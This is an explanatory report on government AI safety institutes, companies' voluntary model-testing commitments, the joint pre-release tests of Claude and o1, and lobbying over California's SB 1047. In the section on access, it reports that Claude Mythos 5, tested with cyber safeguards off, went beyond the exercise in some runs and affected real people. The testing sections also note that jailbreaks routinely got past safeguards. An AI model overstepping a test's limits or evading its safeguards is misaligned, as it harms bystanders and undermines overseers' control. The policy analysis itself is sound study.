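# AI companies and government AI safety institutes: testing, lobbying and the politics of innovation versus user protection

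## What AI safety institutes do and what companies give them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops ways to measure their risks. It usually has no power to regulate the companies that build the models. Britain and the United States announced the first two institutes in November 2023, and Japan set up a third in February 2024. The British institute (AISI) was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026.

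The models come from a small group of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. These are mainly OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. The institutes get access to unreleased models mostly through voluntary memoranda that are not legally binding. The same companies lobby over laws that would make some of this cooperation compulsory, and a common argument in those debates is that rules must enable innovation while protecting users. What a company stands to lose from such a law depends partly on what it already gives the institutes voluntarily and what it gets in return.

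### Testing without legal powers

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. It counts the lack of those powers partly as a strength, because an institute that can't punish anyone stays small, moves fast and avoids much of the politics. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, both evaluates models and regulates the whole AI market in the European Union.

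An AI safety institute can report what it finds, but it lacks a regulator's powers to demand documents, impose fines and sometimes forbid a sale. The trade association techUK (2024) told British companies early on that AISI is not a regulator, that its evaluations are early warnings rather than verdicts that a system is "safe" or "unsafe", and that the developer still decides whether to release it. AISI could not honestly give such verdicts anyway. Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, said in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) that the science of evaluations is not strong enough to "confidently rule out all risks". A test can show that a danger exists, but when it finds none, the model may be harmless or the test may have been too weak.

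A frontier model is a huge file of numbers, called weights, which the company keeps on computers it controls. TIME reported that the British government asked the leading companies for their models' weights in 2023. The companies considered this out of the question, since the weights are their most valuable property and other governments would have wanted them too. Officials dropped the request once they realised that their planned tests would work through a chat interface. They still worried that a company might watch the tests and tune its model to pass them. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of AISI's tests, and the testers agreed to type in nothing classified.

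The officials concluded that keeping the companies friendly mattered more than pressing them. Irving largely conceded this, saying that such a relationship is hard to avoid in a "purely voluntary regime". Companies can also stop agreeing to tests. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release.

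### Four kinds of access

With the most basic form of access, the tester opens an account and uses the public product. The company doesn't have to share secrets or spend staff time, but the tester learns the least. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the filters on a public product can hide what the underlying model can do, and that usage limits may stop a tester from collecting enough answers for sound statistics. The public also already has access to any dangerous capability the tester finds this way.

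Pre-deployment evaluation, the testing of a model before its public release, solves the last of those problems. It mainly requires the company to give testers time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues found that AISI and the private testing organisation Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests but usually can't design new ones, adapt old ones to the model or rerun those that failed. A longer testing period may delay the launch. It may also mean that the version tested differs from the one customers get, because developers keep changing a model until its release.

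Companies can go further and give an institute a version of the model with reduced safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring they add to stop it from helping with harmful tasks. If a fully protected model refuses to help with a bioweapon, the tester can't tell whether it has the knowledge to do so. This matters a lot because anyone who gets around the filters could use any such knowledge. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a May 2026 announcement by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which houses CAISI. Anthropic has given testers a range of versions, from completely unprotected to fully protected, so that they could first develop an attack on the unprotected model and then see which safeguards stopped it.

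A model with its safeguards off is a security risk, because whoever holds it could use it for a real attack or lose control of it. Loss of control has already happened. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI tested Claude Mythos 5 with its cyber safeguards off and live internet access on. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

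The last kind of access is to the company's documents and staff. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes sharing the design of its safeguards, the weaknesses it already knew about, its detailed content rules and live scores from its filters, with daily contact between the teams at critical times. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes sharing prototypes of safeguards, internal policy on biological misuse and the written-out reasoning of the models that monitor other models, with meetings about once a week. Testers with this information can go straight to the likely weak points. They can also check what a company says about itself, which they can't do just by chatting with its model.

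This kind of access is the most burdensome for the company because engineers have to spend time explaining their work instead of building. A leaked list of weaknesses would help attackers, and Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The results can also be misread. OpenAI notes that some of the failures AISI found would have been much harder for an attacker to find without inside help, so a long list of findings from a well-informed tester doesn't mean that a product is worse than a rival's with a shorter list.

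Researchers also often grade access by how far the tester can see into the model. With black-box access, the tester sees only the model's answers, sometimes with its reasoning, even if every safeguard is off. Grey-box access adds some of the internals, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or the ability to train the model further on the tester's own data. White-box access opens all of the internals. Each step allows more reliable tests but reveals more about the model. An outsider can work out parts of a model's size and design from the word probabilities alone. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of this risk by letting testers work through an interface while the weights stay on the company's servers. But *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study of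 private evaluators, found that fear of theft, leaks and tampering has led developers to restrict access, and that there is no agreed standard for "sufficient" access.

### What each side gets

The institutes get knowledge that governments could not build alone. Before 2023, only the developers could run safety tests on unreleased frontier models, and they had a commercial reason to go ahead with release whatever the results. AISI assessed 30 models in its first two years, according to Hurel and colleagues, and CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models. The public has learned less. TIME found in early 2025 that AISI often did not disclose individual results or whether the company had acted on them, though AISI published a first overview of its results that December.

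Companies get expertise that they can't buy. Much of what a government knows about weapons is secret, and the May 2026 agreements allow for testing in classified settings with evaluators from across the government. Anthropic benefited from this kind of expertise outside the institutes when it worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is responsible for the American warhead stockpile, on a filter that detects nuclear misuse. *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public private partnership* reports that the filter already runs on real conversations.

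Companies also get a lot of skilled testing at public expense. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in 2025. CAISI found a way to take over sessions of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for customers, and OpenAI fixed the flaw within one business day.

Outside testing can also give companies credibility. OpenAI says that outside analysis "builds accountability and trust" and links stronger safeguards to wider adoption of AI. AISI does not certify models, but a company can write in its launch documents that AISI tested its model, and a hurried reader may mistake that for certification.

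Fourth, companies get a say in the standards by which others will judge them. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the institute is industry's "primary point of contact" in the American government and helps companies develop voluntary standards. Anyone may comment on its drafts (NIST is taking comments on one about evaluation until February 2027), though few outsiders know as much as the companies do. The institute tests these companies but also defends their interests abroad, since under the same mission statement it must "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

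Araujo and colleagues raise two concerns about regulatory capture, in which public bodies come to serve the industry they oversee. Officials who depend on a company's goodwill may go easy on it, and a friendly voluntary arrangement may weaken the demand for real regulation. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* observed that Britain and others had set up institutes when they might have passed binding rules instead. But governments can influence companies too. Araujo and colleagues think that companies grant access partly because they expect tougher enforcement if they refuse.

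The evidence that testing improves products is decent but one-sided. Both companies describe specific repairs, and OpenAI reports that AISI believes the safeguards it tested became substantially stronger. Neither company gives an example of an institute's findings delaying a launch or otherwise changing a decision to release.

### Which users, whose innovation

Talk of balancing innovation against protection is older than the institutes. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how Boris Johnson's government rebranded Britain's "agile" approach to technology rules as a "pro-innovation" one, and how its 2021 AI strategy promised to "encourage innovation, investment, and protect the public and our fundamental values". That promise is easy to agree with, partly because it does not say what to do when those aims conflict.

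One difficulty is deciding who counts as a user. It may be the paying customer, as with the ChatGPT Agent flaw, which let an attacker impersonate people on websites they had logged in to. It may be a child, for whom the conversation itself can be a greater danger than a hacker. Many of the people at risk aren't users at all, such as the victims of an engineered disease or the bystanders in AISI's cyber test. A government may also be thinking of national interests, such as its power grid or its lead over China. CAISI's mission is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. AISI also studies other risks, including whether models can manipulate the people who talk to them. But a model could pass every weapons test at either institute and still be bad for a thirteen-year-old to talk to.

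"Innovation" is just as ambiguous. A duty to test for bioweapon risks takes a frontier developer some weeks before a launch and is very little burden to a start-up that rents the model. A duty to check the age of everyone who talks to a chatbot could apply to thousands of small firms. Supporters of rules for frontier models have used this difference to argue that governments could regulate only a handful of the riskiest systems. The EU first set its threshold at more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, which only a few models had passed at the time. Critics replied that such rules would centralise power. Some innovators would also gain from a rule. Ritchie and colleagues quote a British think tank, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, warning that innovation may suffer when businesses don't know what the law will be.

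### A scale of rules

Proposals to govern frontier AI differ mainly in how much of the decision they take away from the company. From least to most, they run roughly like this:

1. A voluntary promise. The company agrees to grant access or follow a policy, and can change its mind. The institutes' agreements belong here.
2. A disclosure rule. The law makes a company publish or report its safety practices, and nobody judges whether they suffice. President Biden's executive order of 2023 had a rule of this type, under which developers of the most advanced systems had to report training runs and safety tests to the government.
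3. Mandatory testing without a veto. Someone must test the model, but the company may release it whatever the result.
4. An independent audit. An outside body checks whether the company does what a rule, or its own policy, requires.
5. Approval power. A public authority can block a release or reverse it.

The order is approximate. An audit against a weak policy the company wrote may be less demanding than a tough government test, and a single law can combine several of these measures.

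Two people who both want "crash tests for AI" may want quite different laws, because the United States and Europe regulate car safety differently. In the United States, a carmaker certifies for itself that a model meets the federal crash standards and sells it without prior approval. The regulator buys cars from dealers, crashes them, and can order a recall. That is roughly the third step at launch, with some of the fifth held in reserve. In Europe, an authority must approve the model before anyone can sell it, which is the fifth step. The comparison with AI is also limited, because the American regulator can learn most of what it needs from a car bought at a dealer, while testers of an AI model learn least from the version on sale.

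A legislature has two further choices to make, whichever step of the scale it picks. One is liability, or who pays when something goes wrong. It can combine any of the five steps with strict or lenient liability, and it can add a safe harbour, which protects a company from lawsuits or from another rule if it meets a stated condition. If that condition were passing an institute's test, companies would have a strong reason to volunteer, but their legal protection would depend on a kind of test that, by Irving's own account, can't show that a model is safe.

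The other choice is which government makes the rule. In the United States, both the states and Congress can legislate on AI, and federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. Preemption can raise or lower protection, depending on what replaces the state law. Protection goes up if Congress replaces a state's disclosure rule with approval power, and down if it replaces the rule with nothing. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues for a single national regime in which the federal government leads the testing, since no state can fully match its expertise and resources. This argument is hard to dispute for testing, because so much of the useful knowledge is classified. It is weaker for overriding state laws on disclosure or liability, which states can write and enforce without classified knowledge.

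## 2023–2024: voluntary promises and the first tests before release

The companies made their first public promises about testing before either institute existed. In July 2023 the White House announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight voluntary commitments on AI. Eight more companies, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. xAI is not among the 16 signatories.

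### Eight promises to the White House

The companies promised to have their models red-teamed, meaning that their own staff and outsiders would attack the models to find dangers. The attacks were to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, hacking, a model's ability to control other systems, and harms to society. The outsiders did not have to work for a government, so a company could hire a contractor of its choice.

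The promise also left out every product already in use. CNAS (2023), a think tank in Washington, pointed to an accompanying document that limited the promise to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". In July 2023 that meant models stronger than GPT-4 or Claude 2. Under that wording, a company far behind OpenAI would have promised almost nothing. For the September signatories, the White House changed the threshold to models stronger than the company's own best.

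The White House presented all this as a way to protect the public and ensure that "innovation doesn't come at the expense of Americans' rights and safety", according to the fact sheet quoted in PYMNTS's *White House*. *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House's AI Safeguards* (2023), a summary by the law firm WilmerHale, lists a duty to earn people's trust alongside the duties on safety and security. Companies were to make AI-manipulated media easy to identify, strengthen protections for privacy and children, and keep their models from promoting discrimination.

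The voluntary commitments covered both bioweapons and child protection, but they were much more specific about bioweapons. For consumers, the companies committed "generally" to goals such as "advancing privacy" and "protecting children", and it is hard to say what would break that promise. The commitments were supposed to last until regulation covered the same issues, but nobody set up a way to check compliance in the meantime.

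### Scoring the promises

Two years later, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tried to determine which companies had kept their promises. The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024 for evidence. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

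OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77%, Microsoft with 73%, and Amazon and Meta with 67% each. The average was 53%, and Apple came last with 13%. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety association. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because its existing business practices fitted the commitments better.

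Of the eight commitments, companies did worst on protecting their model weights, where the average score was 17% and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Another commitment included a point for sharing information with government, which only OpenAI and Anthropic received, for the agreements they signed with the American institute in August 2024. Google, Microsoft and Meta had also promised to share information a year earlier, but the researchers found no public evidence that they had done so.

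These scores measure what companies publish about their practices, which may differ from what they do. The companies had promised public reporting under only one of the eight commitments, so a company with excellent security would score zero for it if it published nothing about it. Companies could also earn points too easily. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average score for watermarking AI-generated audio and images was 92%, largely because half of the companies made no models that generate either and passed automatically.

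The scores also don't show whether the promises changed anything. OpenAI might have scored 83% without making them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had kept them, and that companies publish a report on this, for example after six months. This would take little effort and would turn a voluntary promise into something close to a disclosure rule.

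### What the companies agreed to at Bletchley

Britain asked for its own government testers to have access to the companies' models, which the White House had not done. TIME traces the request to a meeting in Downing Street in May 2023 between Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Sunak got each of them to agree that a new British task force could test their latest models before release. In June he announced that they would give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes", though his officials were still trying to work out what that meant.

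That November, Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) complained that only the companies had been testing the safety of new models, and said, "That must change." He announced a "landmark agreement" under which governments and companies would work together on testing models before release. He said this was possible because he and the American vice president, Kamala Harris, had decided to set up two institutes. He also welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that Britain already had.

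The text behind the announcement is much weaker. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) names Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI as participants. These companies and the governments present "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. No company commits to handing over a particular model, by a particular date, with or without its safeguards, and the text includes nothing about what happens if a test goes badly. The governments recognise a role in seeing that outsiders evaluate models "developed within their countries". Read literally, this gives the role for OpenAI's models to the US government rather than the UK's.

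The UK government described the same session in stronger terms elsewhere. In its summary of the summit, it wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. In a press release, it called the outcome a move away from leaving the safety of frontier models solely to the companies. Anyone who read only these two documents would think that the companies had accepted an obligation, but it is hard to find one in the statement itself.

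Company leaders readily praised the new institute, which was easy to do because it couldn't stop a release. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* collects their statements, several of which link innovation to protection. Adam Selipsky of Amazon Web Services spoke of "driving innovation on behalf of our customers and consumers" while putting safeguards in place to protect them. Brad Smith of Microsoft wanted "innovation and safety" to "move forward together". Nick Clegg of Meta looked forward to "effective and workable" benchmarks. He was perhaps the most candid of the three, since "workable" suggests that some tests would be unwelcome.

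### Who let the testers in

Disagreement over what the companies had promised surfaced within three months. *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024) relays a Financial Times report that companies wanted to know how long AISI's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault. People close to the companies stressed that the companies were not legally bound to change or delay a product. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, answered that the companies had agreed to government testing before release and that AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said that if tests revealed risks, "we would expect" companies to act before launch.

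In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not kept their promises. According to a summary by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given AISI their models before deployment, and only Google DeepMind had. TIME later identified Gemini Ultra as one Google model that AISI had tested early. Two people with knowledge of that test said AISI had found no significant risks that weren't already known.

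The companies gave different replies. Anthropic had just released Claude 3, then the most powerful public language model, without first giving AISI a window to test it. Its co-founder Jack Clark called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Meta's spokesperson said that, as an American company, Meta should only have to comply with American regulations. Other company sources worried that tests could leak trade secrets or slow releases.

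Meta's reply has some basis in the Bletchley statement, which tied each government's role to the models developed in its own country, though it sounds evasive. It was weaker as a practical objection because Britain and the United States had by then agreed to test models jointly and share access to them, as UK AISI's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership* records. Anthropic overcame Clark's difficulty within about two months. In June it let AISI test a near-final version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and AISI passed its results to the American institute. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about the launch, contains a plausible guess that AISI had received only shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper.

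In the discussion under the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, some readers doubted that the companies had made any specific commitment. One participant concluded that the companies had probably violated the spirit of an informal agreement but no concrete written one. That seems about right. In their quoted replies to Politico, the companies didn't deny that they had agreed to something, though they would have had every reason to if the government had made it up. But a promise this vague is hard to enforce, even through public embarrassment, because each side can describe it differently and neither can prove the other wrong.

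Outsiders also find it hard to know which companies are keeping the promise. When a member of parliament asked whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta before release, the minister, Narayan, replied that the government does not give "a running commentary on models being tested" (Narayan 2026, *Artificial Intelligence*).

### Seoul and the first American agreements

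At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI, as well as Samsung of South Korea and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, which France held in February 2025. The framework had to set out what level of risk the company would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not do so.

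On paper, this was the strongest promise of the period, since it was the first to make a release depend on the outcome of an assessment. But each company would choose its own thresholds and decide whether it had crossed them. The commitments were weaker on outside testing, and a company could comply fully without ever giving AISI access to an unreleased model. Companies were to consider the results of outside evaluations, including those by their home governments, "as appropriate", and to explain how governments took part in assessing risks, if they did.

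The first formal American agreements followed in August. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum that set up a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" before and after public release. The memoranda also provided for joint research on evaluating and reducing risks. The American institute planned to work with AISI on feedback to both companies.

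NIST published this summary but not the memoranda, so the public didn't learn how many days the testers would get, whether they could see a model without its safeguards, who decided what to publish, or how a company could withdraw. These terms largely determine whether testers can find anything. The companies later renegotiated the agreements under a different administration.

Clark now sounded much keener. In *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI*, Waters quotes him as saying that the institute would "rigorously test our models before widespread deployment". The institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, also linked safety to innovation, calling it "essential to fueling breakthrough technological innovation". If so, there is no trade-off between the two, a position that suits an institute dependent on companies' goodwill.

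OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote of the testing on X, "For many reasons, we think it's important that this happens at the national level." He added that the US "needs to continue to lead", in the statement, which SC Magazine reprinted. He didn't give the reasons, but the timing suggests that one was SB 1047, a state bill on frontier models that California's legislature was about to vote on.

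The case for national testing is strong because so much of the useful knowledge is classified. Companies would also rather explain a model to one team of government scientists than to fifty state teams. But the agreement Altman praised was voluntary, while a state law would have been mandatory. His statement was short, and he may have meant only that the federal government should do the testing. OpenAI later argued at much greater length that the federal government should also make the rules.

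### The joint tests of Claude and o1

The two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on 5 December. Both tests covered biology, hacking, and software and AI development, and the Claude test also covered safeguards. NIST says only that the institutes had access for a "limited period" in each case.

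In many of the tests, the model worked as an agent. The testers gave it a task and tools, such as a command line. The model proposed an action, the testers' software carried it out and returned the result, and the cycle repeated until the model finished or ran out of steps. In the hacking challenges, the model had to break into a practice system and find a hidden string of text. It got ten attempts at each of the American institute's 40 challenges, and a challenge counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

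The main numbers come from NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*. The comparison columns give the best score among the other models in the same exercise.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison | o1 | Best comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public hacking challenges (American institute) | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
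| Hacking at the level of an apprentice (AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving AI models, where 100% is the best human result (American institute) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model seemed much more dangerous than earlier models. o1's most notable result was solving three cryptography challenges that no other model solved. AISI kept its biology findings private, but the American institute found that Claude did significantly worse than human experts on most sets of biology questions. With specialist software, though, Claude beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences.

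Small differences in the table mean little. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of AISI's apprentice-level challenges in the first exercise. The same model solved 46% a month later, when AISI used it as a comparison for o1. The o1 exercise had only 13 challenges at that level, so ten percentage points is little more than one challenge.

The scores are also closer to a lower bound than an upper bound on what the models can do. In their technical report on Claude, US AISI and UK AISI (2024), as the institutes then called themselves, expected real users to find techniques that would improve the model's performance and bypass its safeguards more thoroughly. They had also spent far less on each task than a human would have cost. The version of o1 they received had trouble using tools and formatting its answers, so the testers had to build workarounds. AISI said it didn't have time to assess the upper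 limit of o1's hacking abilities.

The clearest problem the tests found was with Claude's safeguards. The American institute tried publicly available jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals, and most of them worked. AISI added some of its own and found that it could "routinely" get past the safeguards. Both institutes noted that other companies' models had the same weakness and that a company may have other defences against misuse.

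The institutes shared their initial findings with Anthropic before it released Claude and with OpenAI before it released o1, but neither release depended on them. In both technical reports, the institutes warn readers not to treat the results as a sign that a model is "safe or appropriate for release". OpenAI applied its own release rule to o1, stating in the launch document that it could deploy only models that its scorecard rated "medium" risk or below after safeguards. Anthropic mentioned the joint test in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* as part of its work with outside experts. The institutes published their findings four weeks after Claude's launch and 13 days after o1's.

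Both models were weak enough that a failed safeguard probably didn't put many people at risk, and a regulator with the power to block their release might well have approved both. But the tests didn't settle what would happen if one found something really alarming.

### The version tested and the version sold

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had also pointed out in May 2024 that small changes to a product built on a model can alter its behaviour unpredictably and even override its safety features. A test of one version may therefore reveal little about the version customers get later, even if the company doesn't intend to deceive anyone. The institute warned that this left government testers open to a "bait-and-switch".

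Both joint reports warn that tests of an updated version may give different findings. The o1 report (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024) adds that the tested version did not have all the protections planned for the public one, and that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. So the o1 that customers got was better protected than the one the institutes tested, and may also have been more capable. Missing protections can help testers measure what a model can do, but the joint exercise didn't test o1's safeguards, so it couldn't show whether the product was safe to use.

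The institutes responded by planning "more extensive post-deployment evaluations" as far as their agreements allowed, and the American agreements provided for access after release. This is a decent answer to the worry about versions, because testers can examine the same model that customers are using, but customers are already exposed to any problems the testers find.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's broader complaint is that safety depends on how and where people use a product. A test of GPT-4 reveals little about someone else's app built on it. The institute wanted AISI to work with sector regulators on testing such products. It also wanted laws to force companies to hand over models, training data and documentation, and to let AISI and other regulators block a release. It noted that established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that industry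 might have to pay part of the cost.

The Ada Lovelace Institute claimed that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers". That is too strong, since companies have voluntarily fixed flaws that the institutes reported. Two of AISI's leaders, Jade Leung and Oliver Ilott, defended their work by saying that tests give governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene", according to TIME. That defence works only if a government can intervene. The Labour Party won the British election of July 2024 after promising "binding regulation" for the handful of companies that build the most powerful models, but by January 2025 it had not put a bill before Parliament.

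## 2024–2026: state safety bills and the offer to trade testing for exemption

In February 2024, California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, known as SB 1047. The state senate approved it by 32 votes to 1 in May, before Labour won the British election with its own promise of binding rules. Both houses passed an amended version at the end of August, leaving Governor Gavin Newsom to sign or veto it.

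### What SB 1047 required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to very few companies. It covered a model only if training it took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million, or if someone spent more than $10 million on training such a model further. The bill also dealt only with extreme events, which it called critical harms, so it would not have covered a chatbot that harmed one child. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that killed many people or did at least $500 million of damage, and damage on that scale by a model acting largely on its own.

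Before training a covered model, the developer had to secure it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test the model and when it would shut it down. Before release, it had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing a critical harm or materially helping someone else cause one. From 2026, it also had to hire an outside auditor every year and publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. It had to report any safety incident to the state's Attorney General within 72 hours.

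The company judged the risk itself and didn't need official approval before a release, but the Attorney General could sue if that judgment looked careless. If a violation caused death, injury, damage or an imminent threat to public safety, the fine could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model at the bill's threshold, that meant fines of up to $10 million and $30 million. The Attorney General could also seek damages and an injunction, so besides requiring disclosure and audits, the bill gave courts a limited power to keep a model off the market.

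Developers would also have had to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute. The guidance would have remained voluntary, but a company that ignored it might have had to explain why in court.

### What companies and investors wrote

Most of the companies that had promised to test for these dangers opposed a bill to require it. Google told legislators that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Meta said the bill would deter innovation.

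Meta also complained that the bill was "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" (Washington Examiner, *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*), because nobody had agreed on benchmarks for the tests. This was a fair point, and the joint tests of Claude and o1 a few months later showed how rough the methods still were. Meta also argued that developers would stop releasing open models, whose weights anyone can download, for fear of being held responsible for what others did with them. The shutdown duty covered only copies that the developer still controlled, but the developer did have to take reasonable care over modified copies, including those whose safeguards someone had removed. Meta can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, which makes that duty hard to meet but is also a reason to require care before release.

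Investors' objections focused on start-ups. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, called the $100 million threshold "largely meaningless" because even young companies often spend more than that on training. It warned that the law would reach anyone who modified a covered model, that executives could face criminal charges for misjudging a risk, and that companies would leave the state. Some of this was true of the draft, which made executives certify their risk assessments under penalty of perjury, but the final version dropped the perjury clause. It also put the duties on those who trained a covered model or spent more than $10 million adapting one, which excluded almost every start-up building on someone else's model. Wiener said that people had also predicted departures before California's 2018 privacy law and "That did not happen."

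OpenAI said little about the bill's contents. In a letter to Wiener on 21 August, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, supported the aim of safe development but wanted frontier models regulated "at the federal level". OpenAI (2024) also made the same argument as investors about engineers leaving California.

He argued that federal agencies, including the US AI Safety Institute, have the knowledge about weapons, and that states would compete with them for scarce experts. He also argued that a "patchwork of state laws" would hold back innovation and weaken the country against China. In his view, states could still legislate on matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

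Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). He was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state bodies enforcing the safety protocols but did not say which duty was too heavy. Kwon's argument would apply equally to a perfect state law. The federal alternative was also weak. Of the bills in Congress that OpenAI had endorsed, the most relevant was meant to give legal backing to the US AI Safety Institute, which had no power to regulate anyone.

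In a letter to Newsom on the same day, Anthropic (2024) took the opposite view about Congress. It agreed that national security might in theory be a federal matter, but feared that "Congressional action simply will not occur" in time, since serious misuse could be one to three years away. Anthropic was right about Congress, as OpenAI was still saying nearly two years later that the country lacked a national framework.

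Supporters of SB 1047 included the eminent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, while Fei-Fei Li of Stanford opposed it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, supported it because he didn't trust companies to follow their own procedures. He told CalMatters that in 2022 Microsoft had given an early OpenAI model to a few thousand users in India without the approval that internal rules required. He thought the bill would have prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly.

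### What Anthropic's amendments changed

A month before its letter to Newsom, Anthropic (2024) had told the legislature that it would support the bill only with substantial amendments. It objected mainly to "pre-harm enforcement", which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate protocol before anyone had been hurt. Anthropic said that applying its own safety policy to a product for the first time had "uncovered many ambiguities", and that officials with less experience might force the whole industry into bad practices.

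It proposed that companies write and publish their own protocols, and that the state punish them for lying about the protocols or failing to follow them, but not for what the protocols contained. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share the liability. This approach makes good use of what companies know and officials don't. Its weakness is that a mass-casualty attack could cost far more than the company is worth. A developer that fears falling behind its rivals may also accept a small chance of ruin, and liability applies only after people have been harmed.

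The legislature adopted roughly half of the package. It dropped the planned Frontier Model Division, a new regulator, along with an unrelated rule on the pricing of computing power. It narrowed the penalties available before any harm occurred, and told courts to consider the quality of a company's protocol when deciding whether the company had taken reasonable care. But it kept the yearly audits, the requirement that cloud companies check customers who rented enough computing power to train a covered model, and the 72-hour deadline, which Anthropic had wanted to extend to 15 days. It gave some of the division's planned powers to an existing state agency, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would approve that agency's rules on which models the law covered.

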